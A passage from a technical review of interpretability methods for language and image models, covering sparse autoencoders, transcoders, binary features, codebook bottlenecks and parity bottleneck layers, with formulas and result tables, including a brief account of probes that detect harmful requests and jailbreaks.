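All these models work on narrow tasks. In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) argues that large language models need something similar because they increasingly act on the world and some of their actions are irreversible. In his example, a model handles a customer's refund request. If the model has to pass through a readable step that states the amount, the company can check or correct that amount before paying the refund.

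Yang calls this property generative interpretability. A model has it if the computation of a single output exposes intermediate checkpoints that people can understand without a separate tool to recover their meaning. Later steps must also depend on these checkpoints, so that changing one has a predictable effect. In a language model, a single output is one token, often only part of a word, so the checkpoints must appear before the model produces each token.

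This rules out several weaker options. Most current methods study a trained network from the outside, and Yang objects that they recover readable states only after the network has produced its output. He objects to sparse autoencoders partly because he considers them too large to run efficiently inside deployed models, so more efficient versions could weaken his objection. A language model's written reasoning doesn't qualify either, because each written step is itself an output and may not reflect the computation behind it. A company could reject a bad step but couldn't trace it to its source.

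Concept bottleneck models, which pass their predictions through one layer of labelled concepts, come closer. Yang thinks one such layer is not enough to locate an error in a long computation. In support, he cites a theoretical result that any efficiently computable function can be split into a network of simpler ones. The result makes it plausible to check a computation at several points, but it doesn't guarantee that the simpler functions will match concepts people understand.

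Yang also rejects the stronger demand that every part of the model be readable, because the network would then lose the extra room for features that superposition provides. He would instead make a few checkpoints readable and leave the rest of the network continuous.

Latplan meets only half of this definition. A person could change one of its intermediate states and the plan would change, but the state has no meaning without the decoder. Embed2Sym comes closer, since changing a 4 to a 5 raises the sum by one. However, a solver names its symbols after training, which may conflict with Yang's requirement that meanings be part of the model from the start. Yang's own example is NLProlog, which answers questions by constructing a proof. Each step is readable, but a neural network judges whether two expressions are similar enough to allow the step.

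Yang presents an argument and a design goal but tests neither in an experiment. His second condition also leaves a gap, because an output can depend on a checkpoint and still receive information by another route, as in networks where continuous vectors bypass the codebook. Changing the refund amount would then affect the answer, but reading the amount would not reveal everything that influenced the decision.

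Yang names three obstacles to building such models from large language models. One is the lack of a general set of symbols. Experts can write the rules for a narrow field such as theorem proving, but a language model can discuss almost any subject. Yang cites the Cyc project, which began writing down general knowledge in the 1980s, as evidence that people can't do this by hand. He suggests using data to align and merge the many symbolic systems that already exist for separate fields.

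Another obstacle is combining the neural and symbolic parts. Existing models usually follow a fixed sequence of steps designed for one task. Embed2Sym, for example, always identifies digits and then adds them. A language model would need a different sequence for each request. Designers could create one template for each category of task, such as searching for documents, but Yang notes that shared templates usually oversimplify the work.

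The last obstacle is deciding which knowledge should be symbolic. Neural networks are good at representing matters of degree, such as how close two words are in meaning, but a programming language's syntax has exact rules, and a line of code that almost follows them is wrong. Many questions involve both kinds of knowledge. In Embed2Sym's test with sets of digits, the digits were discrete but some of the handwriting was ambiguous, and the network did better when it could leave an ambiguous image undecided.

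## The case for keeping features continuous

Researchers who reject hard discretisation expect losses like Embed2Sym's on ambiguous digits to occur throughout a network, because a feature can be weakly or strongly present but a code records only that it is present. They would rather leave the network unchanged and describe its activations as a sum of features, each with its own strength. Networks also may not need a codebook to work with symbols, since language models seem to develop symbol-like mechanisms during ordinary training.

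### How a sparse autoencoder keeps the strength

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to find a few active features in the activations of a finished network, whose weights stay fixed. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. For an activation vector x, an encoder computes the feature strengths z, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

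z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training sets the weights W and the biases b. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive strength. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Because of superposition, the autoencoder needs many more features than the vector has coordinates. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many, or 73,728 features, for the language model Gemma 2 2B.

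The training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, a weight λ times the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

Three features that point in the same directions as the three codes in the earlier example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), can also encode the vector (0.8, 0.3). With λ = 0.2 and no decoder bias, the loss is lowest when the feature strengths are 0.7, 0.2 and 0. The decoder then returns (0.7, 0.2), which is 0.14 away from the original vector, while vector quantisation returns (1, 0), which is 0.36 away.

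The difference is clearer with a weaker vector in the same direction, (0.4, 0.15). The sparse autoencoder gives strengths of 0.3 and 0.05, so a reader can tell the two inputs apart. Vector quantisation returns (1, 0) for both, and a codebook with two active codes returns (1, 1) for both.

Sparse autoencoders also lose information. In this example, the penalty lowers the strength of every active feature by 0.1 and removes any feature weaker than that. The network's predictions usually get worse when researchers replace the original vector with the rebuilt one. Codebook features avoid this reconstruction error because the network itself computes with the codes.

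### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder shows what a vector contains, but not how the network computed it. A transcoder has the same structure but learns to predict the output of a component, such as an MLP block, from the component's input. Its features therefore describe what the component does.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared the two methods. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear function of the input to the prediction:

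ŷ = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. The interpretability tests used a language model to explain each feature from examples of text that activated it. A scoring model then used the explanation to judge whether a new passage activated the feature (the detection test) or whether the highlighted words were the ones that activated it (the fuzzing test). Half of the passages contained the feature, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The table shows results with 32 active features. The loss increase is how much worse a language model predicted text when the sparse autoencoder (SAE) or skip transcoder replaced the output of one of its components.

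| Language model | Fuzzing, SAE / skip transcoder (%) | Detection, SAE / skip transcoder (%) | Loss increase, SAE / skip transcoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 74.6 / 86.4 | 70.2 / 80.9 | 1.10 / 0.73 |
| Pythia 410M | 78.4 / 89.5 | 72.7 / 83.8 | 0.49 / 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2 / 85.7 | 71.7 / 79.4 | 1.50 / 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5 / 84.6 | 75.8 / 79.6 | 1.60 / 0.53 |

Skip transcoders did better on every measure, but part of their prediction bypasses the features through W_skip. Paulo and colleagues leave analysis of this part to later work. Without W_skip, the transcoder for Pythia 160M was almost as interpretable, but it raised the loss by 1.23 per cent, slightly more than the sparse autoencoder did.

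### Why concepts might add up and scale

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, give a theoretical reason to expect features with continuous strengths. They start by observing that an image network's vectors roughly add up. For example, the vector for a picture of an elephant plus the vector for a picture of a pink ball is close to the vector for a picture of both. They report that this held in ten further examples, but not for the pixels themselves, where adding two pictures only produces a blurry mixture.

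A representation is additive if r(z₁ + z₂) = r(z₁) + r(z₂), where r(z) is the network's vector for a set of concepts z. For continuous functions, this implies that r(αz) = αr(z), so a concept at twice the strength contributes twice as much to the vector. Klindt and colleagues combine two bodies of theory to argue that such features can be recovered. The first shows that a classifier's vectors are a linear function of the underlying concepts if the network has reached the best possible solution, all the concepts matter to its task, and no two sets of concepts give the same vector. The second shows when a sparse code can recover the concepts from a linear mixture, even if there are more concepts than dimensions.

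The argument supports sparse autoencoders better than it supports continuous strengths. Klindt and colleagues illustrate a concept with a variable that is 1 if the picture contains an elephant and 0 if it doesn't. Such concepts also add up, and rounding their strengths would lose nothing. The theory favours continuous features only for concepts that come in degrees, such as how pink a ball is.

### Symbol-like mechanisms without a codebook

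Another argument for leaving networks alone is that they may learn to use symbols unaided. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama 3 70B completes patterns of arbitrary words. For example, the model might read "lamp river lamp" and "cloud spoon cloud", followed by "tiger paper". The pattern is ABA, so the next word should be "tiger". If the examples were like "river lamp lamp", the pattern would be ABB and the answer would be "paper". The words are random, so knowing which words usually occur together doesn't help. The model was right 95 per cent of the time after two examples.

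Yang and colleagues proposed that three groups of attention heads solve the task in sequence:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, represent each word by its role (A or B), which they determine from its relations to the other words in the same example.
- Symbolic induction heads, in intermediate layers, predict the role of the next word from the sequence of roles.
- Retrieval heads, in late layers, find the word that has this role in the current example.

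Copying activations between pairs of prompts can test whether heads pass on roles or words. In one pair, the first prompt follows the pattern ABA and ends with "tiger paper", while the second follows ABB and ends with "paper tiger". The right answer to both is "tiger", but it has role A in the first prompt and role B in the second. If a head passes on the word, copying its output from the second prompt into the first should leave the answer unchanged. If it passes on role B, the answer should change to "paper". Copying the outputs of a fairly small number of early and intermediate heads produced this change. A similar test identified the retrieval heads.

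When Yang and colleagues switched off the heads with the largest effects, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off the least relevant heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only once almost all the heads in the model were off. The copying and switching-off tests each used only 20 prompts, but tests of where the heads directed their attention used 1,378 prompts for each pattern and had consistent results.

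The outputs of the first two groups of heads varied mainly with the role, but they also kept some information about the particular word, so the roles were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues therefore call the mechanism approximate symbol processing and suggest that this information might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others. A codebook could remove the information, but the network may use it for something else.

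The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another possible case, in which language models develop discrete internal representations of intermediate states as they solve multi-digit arithmetic problems.

Later experiments suggest that such mechanisms depend on varied training data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on the same two patterns. They calculated the average difference between the activations for ABA and ABB and added it to the activations for new prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which this changed the answer to the one the other pattern requires.

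The flip rate was near zero with 200 training examples and 100 per cent with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words, it was 5 per cent when the model learned two patterns and 95 per cent when it learned ten. The models that learned two patterns still solved new problems of the same kind, so right answers alone don't show that a model uses roles. Even a network without attention reached 100 per cent, although the change affected its entire hidden vector and not just the position of one word.

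These small models developed only one of the three groups of heads found in Llama, the symbol abstraction heads, and applied the pattern by gradually rotating the vectors from layer to layer. In both studies, the symbols are directions in a continuous space, so a network can evidently work with something like a variable without a finite list of codes. But finding these symbols required tests designed for one simple task, and neither study gives a general method for listing the symbols a model uses. A codebook provides such a list from the start, even if many of its entries have no obvious meaning.

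### What happens when the strengths become zero or one

Tamkin and colleagues objected that a neuron's weak activations can hide information, and the same objection applies to sparse autoencoders. People usually label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature that activates strongly or moderately on comments in computer code but weakly on all kinds of ordinary text, so the label "code comments" would be wrong for about three tenths of its activation range.

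They tested the objection directly by forcing every feature to be either 0 or 1:

x̂ = W_dec Binarise[TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)] + b_dec

Binarise turns every positive strength into 1. In the small example, strengths of 0.7 and 0.2 both become 1, so the decoder can no longer distinguish them. A straight-through estimator passes the gradient through this step. Most of the experiments used skip transcoders on two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B.

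On the smaller model, binary features matched or exceeded continuous ones in average interpretability score. But they had a larger reconstruction error and increased the language model's loss more, so the strengths of the continuous features evidently contained information that mattered for prediction.

Binary transcoders also had more features that were active extremely often. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature was active on over half of all tokens, while no continuous feature was active on more than 10 per cent. Most of these very frequent features were hard to interpret. Quirke and colleagues suspect that they carry the information that weak activations would otherwise have held.

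For example, suppose a continuous feature's strength is evenly distributed between 0 and 1. Two binary features with lengths of 0.5 and 0.25 can approximate it as 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Each is active about half the time, but neither represents a concept of its own.

An ordinary average of feature scores gives little weight to the few features that are active most often. If 99 features each score 0.9 and are active on 0.1 per cent of tokens, and one scores 0.5 and is active on 50 per cent, the ordinary average is 0.90. Weighting each feature by how often it is active gives 0.57, which better reflects what a person would see when reading the features active on a typical token.

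With this adjustment, binary features lost their advantage on the smaller model, where continuous features scored slightly better, but kept it on the larger model. The scores in the table combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

| SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, ordinary average | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection, ordinary average | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
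| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

The results for the larger model come from a single training run, while those for the smaller one are averages over three. One run is too few to conclude that binary features work better in larger models, but the table also makes it hard to conclude that weighting always cancels their advantage.

Quirke and colleagues also tested how well a classifier could recognise concepts from a few features of the smaller model. Binary features scored higher than continuous ones in three of the four layers tested (66.9 against 60.3 in layer 9, for example) and lower in the first layer (64.5 against 69.4). A binary version trained with Gumbel-softmax scored at least as high as the continuous one in all four.

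Quirke and colleagues call their main result negative and do not recommend binary features for most purposes. When they removed the mixing of unrelated meanings from weak activations, it reappeared in very frequent features, so they suspect, but cannot prove, that some mixing is unavoidable. Their test is limited because a skip transcoder's linear path stays continuous, so some information about activation strength could still reach the output without passing through a binary feature.

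### Negative results on practical tasks

Researchers also have to show that the features sparse autoencoders find are useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks* and announced that they would give this research a lower priority. In an earlier progress update, the team had named scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals.

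Their main test was detecting harmful requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on some kinds of request and jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards) and tested them on others. They expected a classifier based on a few readable features to do well on the new kinds, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. They compared it with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the coordinates of the original activation vector.

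On the new kinds of request, the linear probe's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one) was over 0.999. A classifier based on a single feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data and did well on similar requests, but did distinctly worse than the probe on new ones. Training the sparse autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

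Smith and colleagues then trained linear probes on the vectors that the sparse autoencoders had reconstructed. These probes lost only about 0.002 in AUROC on similar requests, but between 0.04 and 0.05 on new ones. The autoencoders had therefore discarded information that mattered for the task. The winning method used the continuous vector without rounding it or selecting features, so this result doesn't favour codebooks.

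*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) pointed out that earlier studies reporting success each examined one example in detail and compared it with baselines of varying rigour. According to Smith and colleagues, the paper tested many datasets and found that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders rarely won, and that the few wins came mainly when many of the training labels were wrong. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that promising early results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

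The features had one practical benefit, which was helping Smith and colleagues find faults in their data. One of the best features for separating harmful requests from harmless ones responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless set contained questions. Correcting such faults also helped the linear probe, so the final comparison may understate the value of the autoencoders. Smith and colleagues still consider the autoencoders useful for investigating unexplained behaviour.

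### Replies and attempted repairs

One reader of these results objected that the test starts from a human definition of harm. The model may use a slightly different concept, and a sparse autoencoder that found the model's own concept would score worse than a probe trained on human labels. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to understand the model, but it doesn't help someone who needs to detect harmful requests.

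Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied to Smith and colleagues that approximate features can be useful even if they are not the network's true units. His example was a classifier that predicts people's occupations from their biographies but relies partly on gender. Researchers can read its features and remove those related to gender, without any examples labelled by gender. Marks conceded that deleting certain words also works well on this task, which weakens the example as evidence.

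Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to fix the method for image models. They scored 65,536 features by how well each matched a concept and how well it could steer another model's output towards that concept. Only 19 per cent were above average on both scores. About 39 per cent were above average on the first and 44 per cent on the second, so about 17 per cent would be above average on both if the scores were unrelated. How well a feature matches a concept therefore barely predicts how well it can steer the output.

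Their fix removes the features with the lowest combined scores and adds concepts users chose in advance. It improved interpretability by 32.1 per cent and steering by 14.5 per cent on average. The feature strengths stay continuous, but users now have to supply some of the concepts, as they do for models with labelled attributes.

Tests on artificial data also raise doubts about sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mostly the most common ones, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. These three included Matryoshka autoencoders, which Smith and colleagues had singled out as a promising improvement. The fourth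 type, which uses TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

On real language models, fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 for interpretability and 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's output, while versions with some parts kept at or near random values scored 0.87 and 0.73. In one of the partly random versions, training could still turn each feature by up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction. Even so, a high interpretability score is weak evidence that the network uses a feature. The same caution applies to the scores for binary features and transcoders.

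### Whether strength is content or noise

Supporters of continuous features and supporters of discrete symbols agree that when a feature activates weakly, the input often doesn't match the feature's label. They disagree about whether the strength of an activation carries information that an explanation should keep. If it does, a codebook discards part of what the network represents. Otherwise the strength is noise that a clean symbol should leave out, and a sparse autoencoder preserves variation that people will either ignore or misread.

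Loss increases after binarisation, which suggests that feature strengths carry information the network needs, but this information need not concern the concept in the label. A feature labelled "anger" might be active at 0.2 because a text expresses mild annoyance, or because the text is about something else that overlaps with the same direction. Some of the mismatch between labels and weak activations also comes from the method used to extract the features, since Paulo and colleagues found that explanations of transcoder features stayed accurate at lower strengths than explanations of sparse autoencoder features did.

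Whether a feature needs to be continuous may vary by feature. Quirke and colleagues suggest mixing binary and continuous features and letting the data determine the proportion. Researchers could test a feature by changing its strength while keeping the same set of features active. If raising "anger" from 0.2 to 0.8 makes the model's text steadily angrier, the strength is part of the feature's meaning. If the text changes in some unrelated way, the label describes only part of what the feature does, and if nothing changes, a binary feature would have been enough.

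## What discretisation costs in accuracy

A sparse autoencoder's errors affect only the description of a network, because the network keeps computing with its original vectors. In a network with built-in codebooks, each layer can pass on only the information its codes express, and losing the rest may make the predictions worse.

### How much a choice of codes can carry

Choosing one of 10,000 codes conveys log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. If k codes are active at once, the model adds them together, so their order doesn't matter. For a codebook of C codes, the capacity is therefore

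bits = log₂( C! / (k! (C − k)!) )

Choosing eight codes in order from 10,000 would carry 8 × 13.29 = 106.3 bits. But the codes are added together, so all 8! = 40,320 orderings of the same eight codes give the same sum, which removes 15.3 bits and leaves 91. By comparison, the transformer that Tamkin and colleagues trained on a finite state machine has vectors of 128 numbers. Each vector holds 512 bits even if its numbers are rounded to 4 bits each.

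Enlarging the codebook adds little capacity. Doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000 codes adds one bit per active code, which raises the capacity of eight active codes from 91 to 99 bits. Doubling the number of active codes to 16 while keeping the codebook at 10,000 raises capacity to about 168 bits. A codebook with only one active code would need 2⁹¹ entries, or about 2.5 × 10²⁷, to match eight active codes out of 10,000. Activating more codes is thus the most efficient way to add capacity, but a person has to read all of them at every token. A larger codebook doesn't make a single token harder to read, but it gives people more codes to name.

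Each layer has its own codebooks, so a deeper model can carry more information but also gives a person more codes to read. The state-machine transformer has 20 codebooks, one for each of the four attention heads and the MLP block in each of its four layers. With one active code per codebook, they carry at most 266 bits per token, and a person reads 20 codes. With 128 active codes per codebook, a person would have to read 2,560 codes to follow how the model processes one digit.

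These figures are upper limits. Suppose a codebook has four codes, pointing right, up, left and down, and two are active at a time. There are six possible pairs, but no vector has two opposite codes as its closest matches. Only the four neighbouring pairs can occur, so the capacity is 2 bits instead of 2.6. Unused codes reduce the capacity further. The first MLP block in the single-code version of the state-machine model used only 11 of its 10,000 codes, so its choice of code can carry at most 3.5 bits.

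### Results on the state machine

Tamkin and colleagues trained several versions of the state-machine model. The bits in the table come from the formula above, and a valid transition is one that the machine's rules allow.

| Codebooks on | Active codes | Codebook size | Bits per codebook | Loss | Next digit correct (%) | Valid transitions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 1.179 | 46.36 | 96.77 |
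| Heads only | 1 | 2,000 | 11 | 1.180 | 46.33 | 96.39 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 1 | 10,000 | 13 | 1.269 | 45.27 | 63.65 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 4 | 2,000 | 39 | 1.204 | 46.04 | 76.32 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 16 | 20,000 | 184 | 1.183 | 46.32 | 91.53 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 128 | 20,000 | 1,112 | 1.178 | 46.38 | 95.82 |

How much discretisation hurts performance depends on the measure. With one active code on both heads and MLP blocks, the share of correct digits fell by only about one percentage point, but the share of valid transitions fell by 33 points. Digit accuracy is an insensitive measure here because even a perfect model can't predict which of ten equally likely successors comes next. The same uncertainty means the average loss can't go below ln 10, or 2.30, per successor, which is 1.15 for each of the two digits. The original model was about 0.03 above this minimum and the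 single-code model about 0.12, so the avoidable part of the loss roughly quadrupled.

Despite this drop, one code can carry enough information for the task, up to 13.3 bits. Predicting the first digit of the next state requires distinguishing 100 states, which takes 6.6 bits. Predicting the second requires distinguishing 686 combinations of a state and a following digit, which takes 9.4 bits. But the last MLP block used only 247 codes for these 786 situations, so some had to share a code. States that share a code tend to have similar but not identical successors, which could explain many of the invalid transitions.

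The version with 128 active codes nearly matched the original, but it hardly counts as a bottleneck. Its capacity of 1,112 bits is more than twice the 512 bits of the rounded vector, and exceeds even the 1,024 bits needed to store a head's 32 output coordinates at 32 bits each. The model with codebooks only on the heads also came close to the original with one active code per head, but its MLP blocks have no bottleneck.

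### Results on natural language

Tamkin and colleagues report each model's loss and next-token accuracy on stories and Wikipedia articles. The grouped version splits the MLP output into 16 parts and gives each part its own codebook.

| Text | Model | Active codes | Loss | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 410 million parameters, no codebooks | – | 2.41 | 50.52 |
| Wikipedia | 160 million parameters, no codebooks | – | 2.72 | 46.75 |
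| Wikipedia | 410 million, heads | 8 per head | 2.74 | 46.68 |
| Wikipedia | 410 million, heads | 64 per head | 2.55 | 48.44 |
| Wikipedia | 410 million, MLP blocks | 100 | 3.03 | 42.47 |
| Wikipedia | 410 million, MLP blocks, grouped | 64 in each of 16 groups | 2.57 | 48.46 |
| Stories | One layer, fine-tuned, no codebooks | – | 1.57 | 59.27 |
| Stories | One layer, heads | 8 per head | 1.66 | 57.91 |
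| Stories | One layer, MLP block | 100 | 1.57 | 59.47 |

With eight active codes per head, the Wikipedia model predicted about as well as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters, so the codebooks cancelled the benefit of having two and a half times as many parameters. Perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, rose by 39 per cent, from 11.1 to 15.5. With 64 active codes per head, the model recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, but a person would have eight times as many codes to read.

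Accuracy fell much less on children's stories. Codebooks on the attention heads reduced it by 1.4 points, and a codebook on the MLP block did not reduce it. Both codebook models also had a lower loss than the original story model's 1.82, but they had received further training and the original had not. The fine-tuned model in the table is therefore the fairer baseline.

A codebook with 100 active codes thus didn't reduce the story model's accuracy, but it greatly reduced the Wikipedia model's. The story model has one layer and processes simple text, whereas the Wikipedia model has 24 layers and processes varied text. Because the models differ in both depth and text difficulty, the results don't show which explains the difference in accuracy loss.

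In a summary on Stanford's AI blog, Tamkin and colleagues write that language models with codebooks on both heads and MLP blocks show little drop in accuracy. The results in their paper support this only in part, because they cover language models with codebooks on the heads or on the MLP blocks, but not on both. The researchers also trained a one-layer story model with both, but they don't give its accuracy. The only accuracy figures for both come from the state machine, where accuracy fell by one to 33 points. The paper therefore doesn't establish how much accuracy a language model loses when codebooks record everything its layers contribute.

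### Fewer symbols in the knowledge tree

The knowledge tree's errors reduce its distillation accuracy but don't affect the classifier it imitates. In the supplement to their 2023 paper, Santhirasekaram and colleagues measured how distillation accuracy changes with the number of symbols in the tree's two lower levels. The top level had four symbols for MNIST's handwritten digits and two for AFHQ's animal faces.

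| Symbols in the lowest and middle levels | MNIST, 2 dim. | MNIST, 16 dim. | AFHQ, 2 dim. | AFHQ, 16 dim. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 and 64 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 256 and 64 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 256 and 32 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 128 and 32 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 64 and 16 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

In 16 dimensions, halving the number of symbols at both levels, from 256 and 64 to 128 and 32, did not change accuracy on digits but lowered it by 7 points on animal faces. Halving them again lowered accuracy by 5 points on digits and another 8 on animal faces. Larger codebooks did not always help. In 16 dimensions, the tree with 512 symbols did slightly worse than the one with 256. Gaps of about two points may be due to chance.

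Santhirasekaram and colleagues looked for the smallest tree that reached a distillation accuracy of 90 per cent. They chose 128 and 32 symbols for MNIST and 256 and 64 for AFHQ, which fits that target if they applied it in two dimensions. In 16 dimensions, 64 and 16 symbols would have been enough for MNIST, and 128 and 32 for AFHQ. Extra dimensions can therefore make up for fewer symbols, but a 16-dimensional space can't be plotted directly.

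For AFHQ, the supplement gives two top-level symbols in its results by codebook size but three in its list of chosen sizes. The main results probably used two, because the published scores match the two-symbol tree and the method's formula gives two symbols for three classes.

On harder images, the tree missed the 90 per cent target even in 16 dimensions, scoring 88 per cent on STL10's photographs and 84 per cent on chest x-rays. Santhirasekaram and colleagues suggest that complex data may need more top-level symbols, so that several combinations can stand for the same class, but the supplement doesn't compare codebook sizes for these datasets. Limited capacity is unlikely to be the problem. The network turns each photograph into a grid of 16 vectors and maps each vector to one of four top-level symbols, which allows up to 32 bits per image, while naming one of ten classes takes only 3.3.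 More likely, the symbols group together features that the classifier treats differently.

Santhirasekaram and colleagues measured how well the tree copies the classifier, mistakes included, so these scores also don't show how accurately the tree labels the images. That accuracy can still be given a range if the score is the share of images on which the two agree, measured on the same images as the classifier's accuracy. The STL10 classifier is right on 97 per cent of images, so a tree that agrees with it on 88 per cent could be right on 85 to 91 per cent. The x-ray classifier is right on 81 per cent. If it only separates normal from abnormal images, a tree that agrees with it on 84 per cent could be right on 65 to 97 per cent. Using the tree on its own would require a separate test against the true labels.

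### Parity bottleneck layers

A wide codebook in every layer also takes a lot of memory. A codebook of 32,768 directions, each with 2,048 coordinates, contains 67 million numbers. In a model with 24 layers, that makes 1.6 billion numbers, more than many small language models have in total. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) avoids storing the codebook by calculating each direction from its index.

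The sign of each coordinate depends on a fixed selection of digits from the feature's number in binary. The coordinate is positive if the selected digits contain an even number of ones and negative if they contain an odd number. Feature 5, for example, is 101 in binary. A coordinate that uses the first and last digits is positive because there are two ones, while a coordinate that uses the first two digits is negative because there is only one. All coordinates have the same absolute value, 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates.

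Two such directions are nearly perpendicular if their signs differ on about half the coordinates, because the agreements and disagreements then cancel. Mack and colleagues choose the selections of digits with a method from the theory of error-correcting codes. They prove that the cosine similarity of any two features is never larger in size than

2/√d + 1/d

For 2,048 coordinates, the limit is about 0.04. The table of selections has 2,048 rows and 22 columns of single bits. It takes up less than six kilobytes and can produce over four million directions. The first 2,048 features are an exception, since each is one coordinate of the vector.

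The model also searches a fixed hierarchy instead of comparing a vector with every feature. Each feature has a set of children at the next level. In the three-level version, the model keeps the 16 strongest of 1,024 features at the first level. It then scores 256 children for each of these, or 4,096 candidates out of 32,768, and keeps 32. The last level likewise keeps 64 features out of 131,072. In early trials, up to 90 per cent of the features fell out of use during training, much as in codebook collapse. The researchers solved this by judging each score against that feature's average and spread.

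These features aren't strictly codes, because each active feature keeps a continuous strength, which can be negative. Like codebook features, though, the design sets a hard limit on how many features can be active. The bottleneck sits in front of every MLP block, so the block receives only the active features. The attention heads have no bottleneck. Placing one there gave a similar loss, but the features looked less interpretable.

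Mack and colleagues trained their models on 20 billion tokens and compared them with ordinary transformers of the same size that reached nearly the same loss. The table shows the two-level versions. A learned bottleneck stores its directions and compares each vector with all of them.

| | About 200 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, parity / ordinary | 3.158 / 3.135 | 2.808 / 2.828 |
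| Training tokens, parity / ordinary | 20 billion / 2.13 billion | 20 billion / 3.0 billion |
| Ratio of tokens | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Time per token, parity against ordinary | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Time per token, learned bottleneck against ordinary | 4.62 | 3.15 |
| Tokens × time, parity against ordinary | about 14 | about 8 |

Calculating the directions solves most of the speed problem. The larger model needed only 22 per cent more time per token, whereas a learned bottleneck more than tripled the time. Most of the remaining overhead comes from slower learning, since the parity models needed about seven to nine times as much text. Better hardware or software would not remove that need, and a developer who already trains on most of the suitable text may not be able to find seven times as much.

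Mack and colleagues report that training the larger model takes 8 to 14 times the total resources of ordinary training, but their measurements imply about 8 times for the larger model and 14 for the smaller one. The multiple appears to fall with size, although the two baselines were trained differently. The larger ordinary model completed a training schedule planned for 3 billion tokens. The smaller one stopped early in a schedule planned for 10 billion, before the gradual reduction in learning rate that usually lowers the loss. At the larger size, another ordinary model that stopped early needed 6.82 billion tokens to reach the same loss, more than twice as many as the model that finished. The smaller baseline could probably have reached its loss with less text too, so the true ratio of training text for the smaller model may be well above 9.4.

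The results also don't show how much discretisation raises the loss for the same amount of training, because neither ordinary model trained on 20 billion tokens. The parity model can match the loss of a lightly trained ordinary model, but it is unclear whether it can match that of a fully trained one.

### Limited capacity or imperfect training

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when a task needs more distinctions than the active codes can express, but several results suggest that much of the measured loss comes from training. Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks with one active code per head to a trained state-machine model and continued training it. The model produced valid transitions 96.39 per cent of the time, compared with 52.35 per cent for the same design trained from random weights. Both versions had the same capacity, so the difference must come from how they learned, although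 the researchers did not tune the second version's settings thoroughly and the first had the advantage of earlier training.

Training the codebooks at ten times the learning rate of the rest of the network also improved the grouped Wikipedia model's accuracy by 4 to 5 per cent. The other codebook models on Wikipedia used the standard rate, so the poor result for ungrouped MLP codebooks may partly be due to an unsuitable learning rate.

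The knowledge tree provides similar evidence. Santhirasekaram and colleagues placed its symbols on a hyperboloid as well as in the Poincaré ball, two descriptions of the same hyperbolic space. With the smallest codebooks and 16 dimensions, distillation accuracy on AFHQ was 0.92 on the hyperboloid and 0.83 in the ball. The number of symbols and the geometry were the same, so the nine-point gap must come from training or chance.

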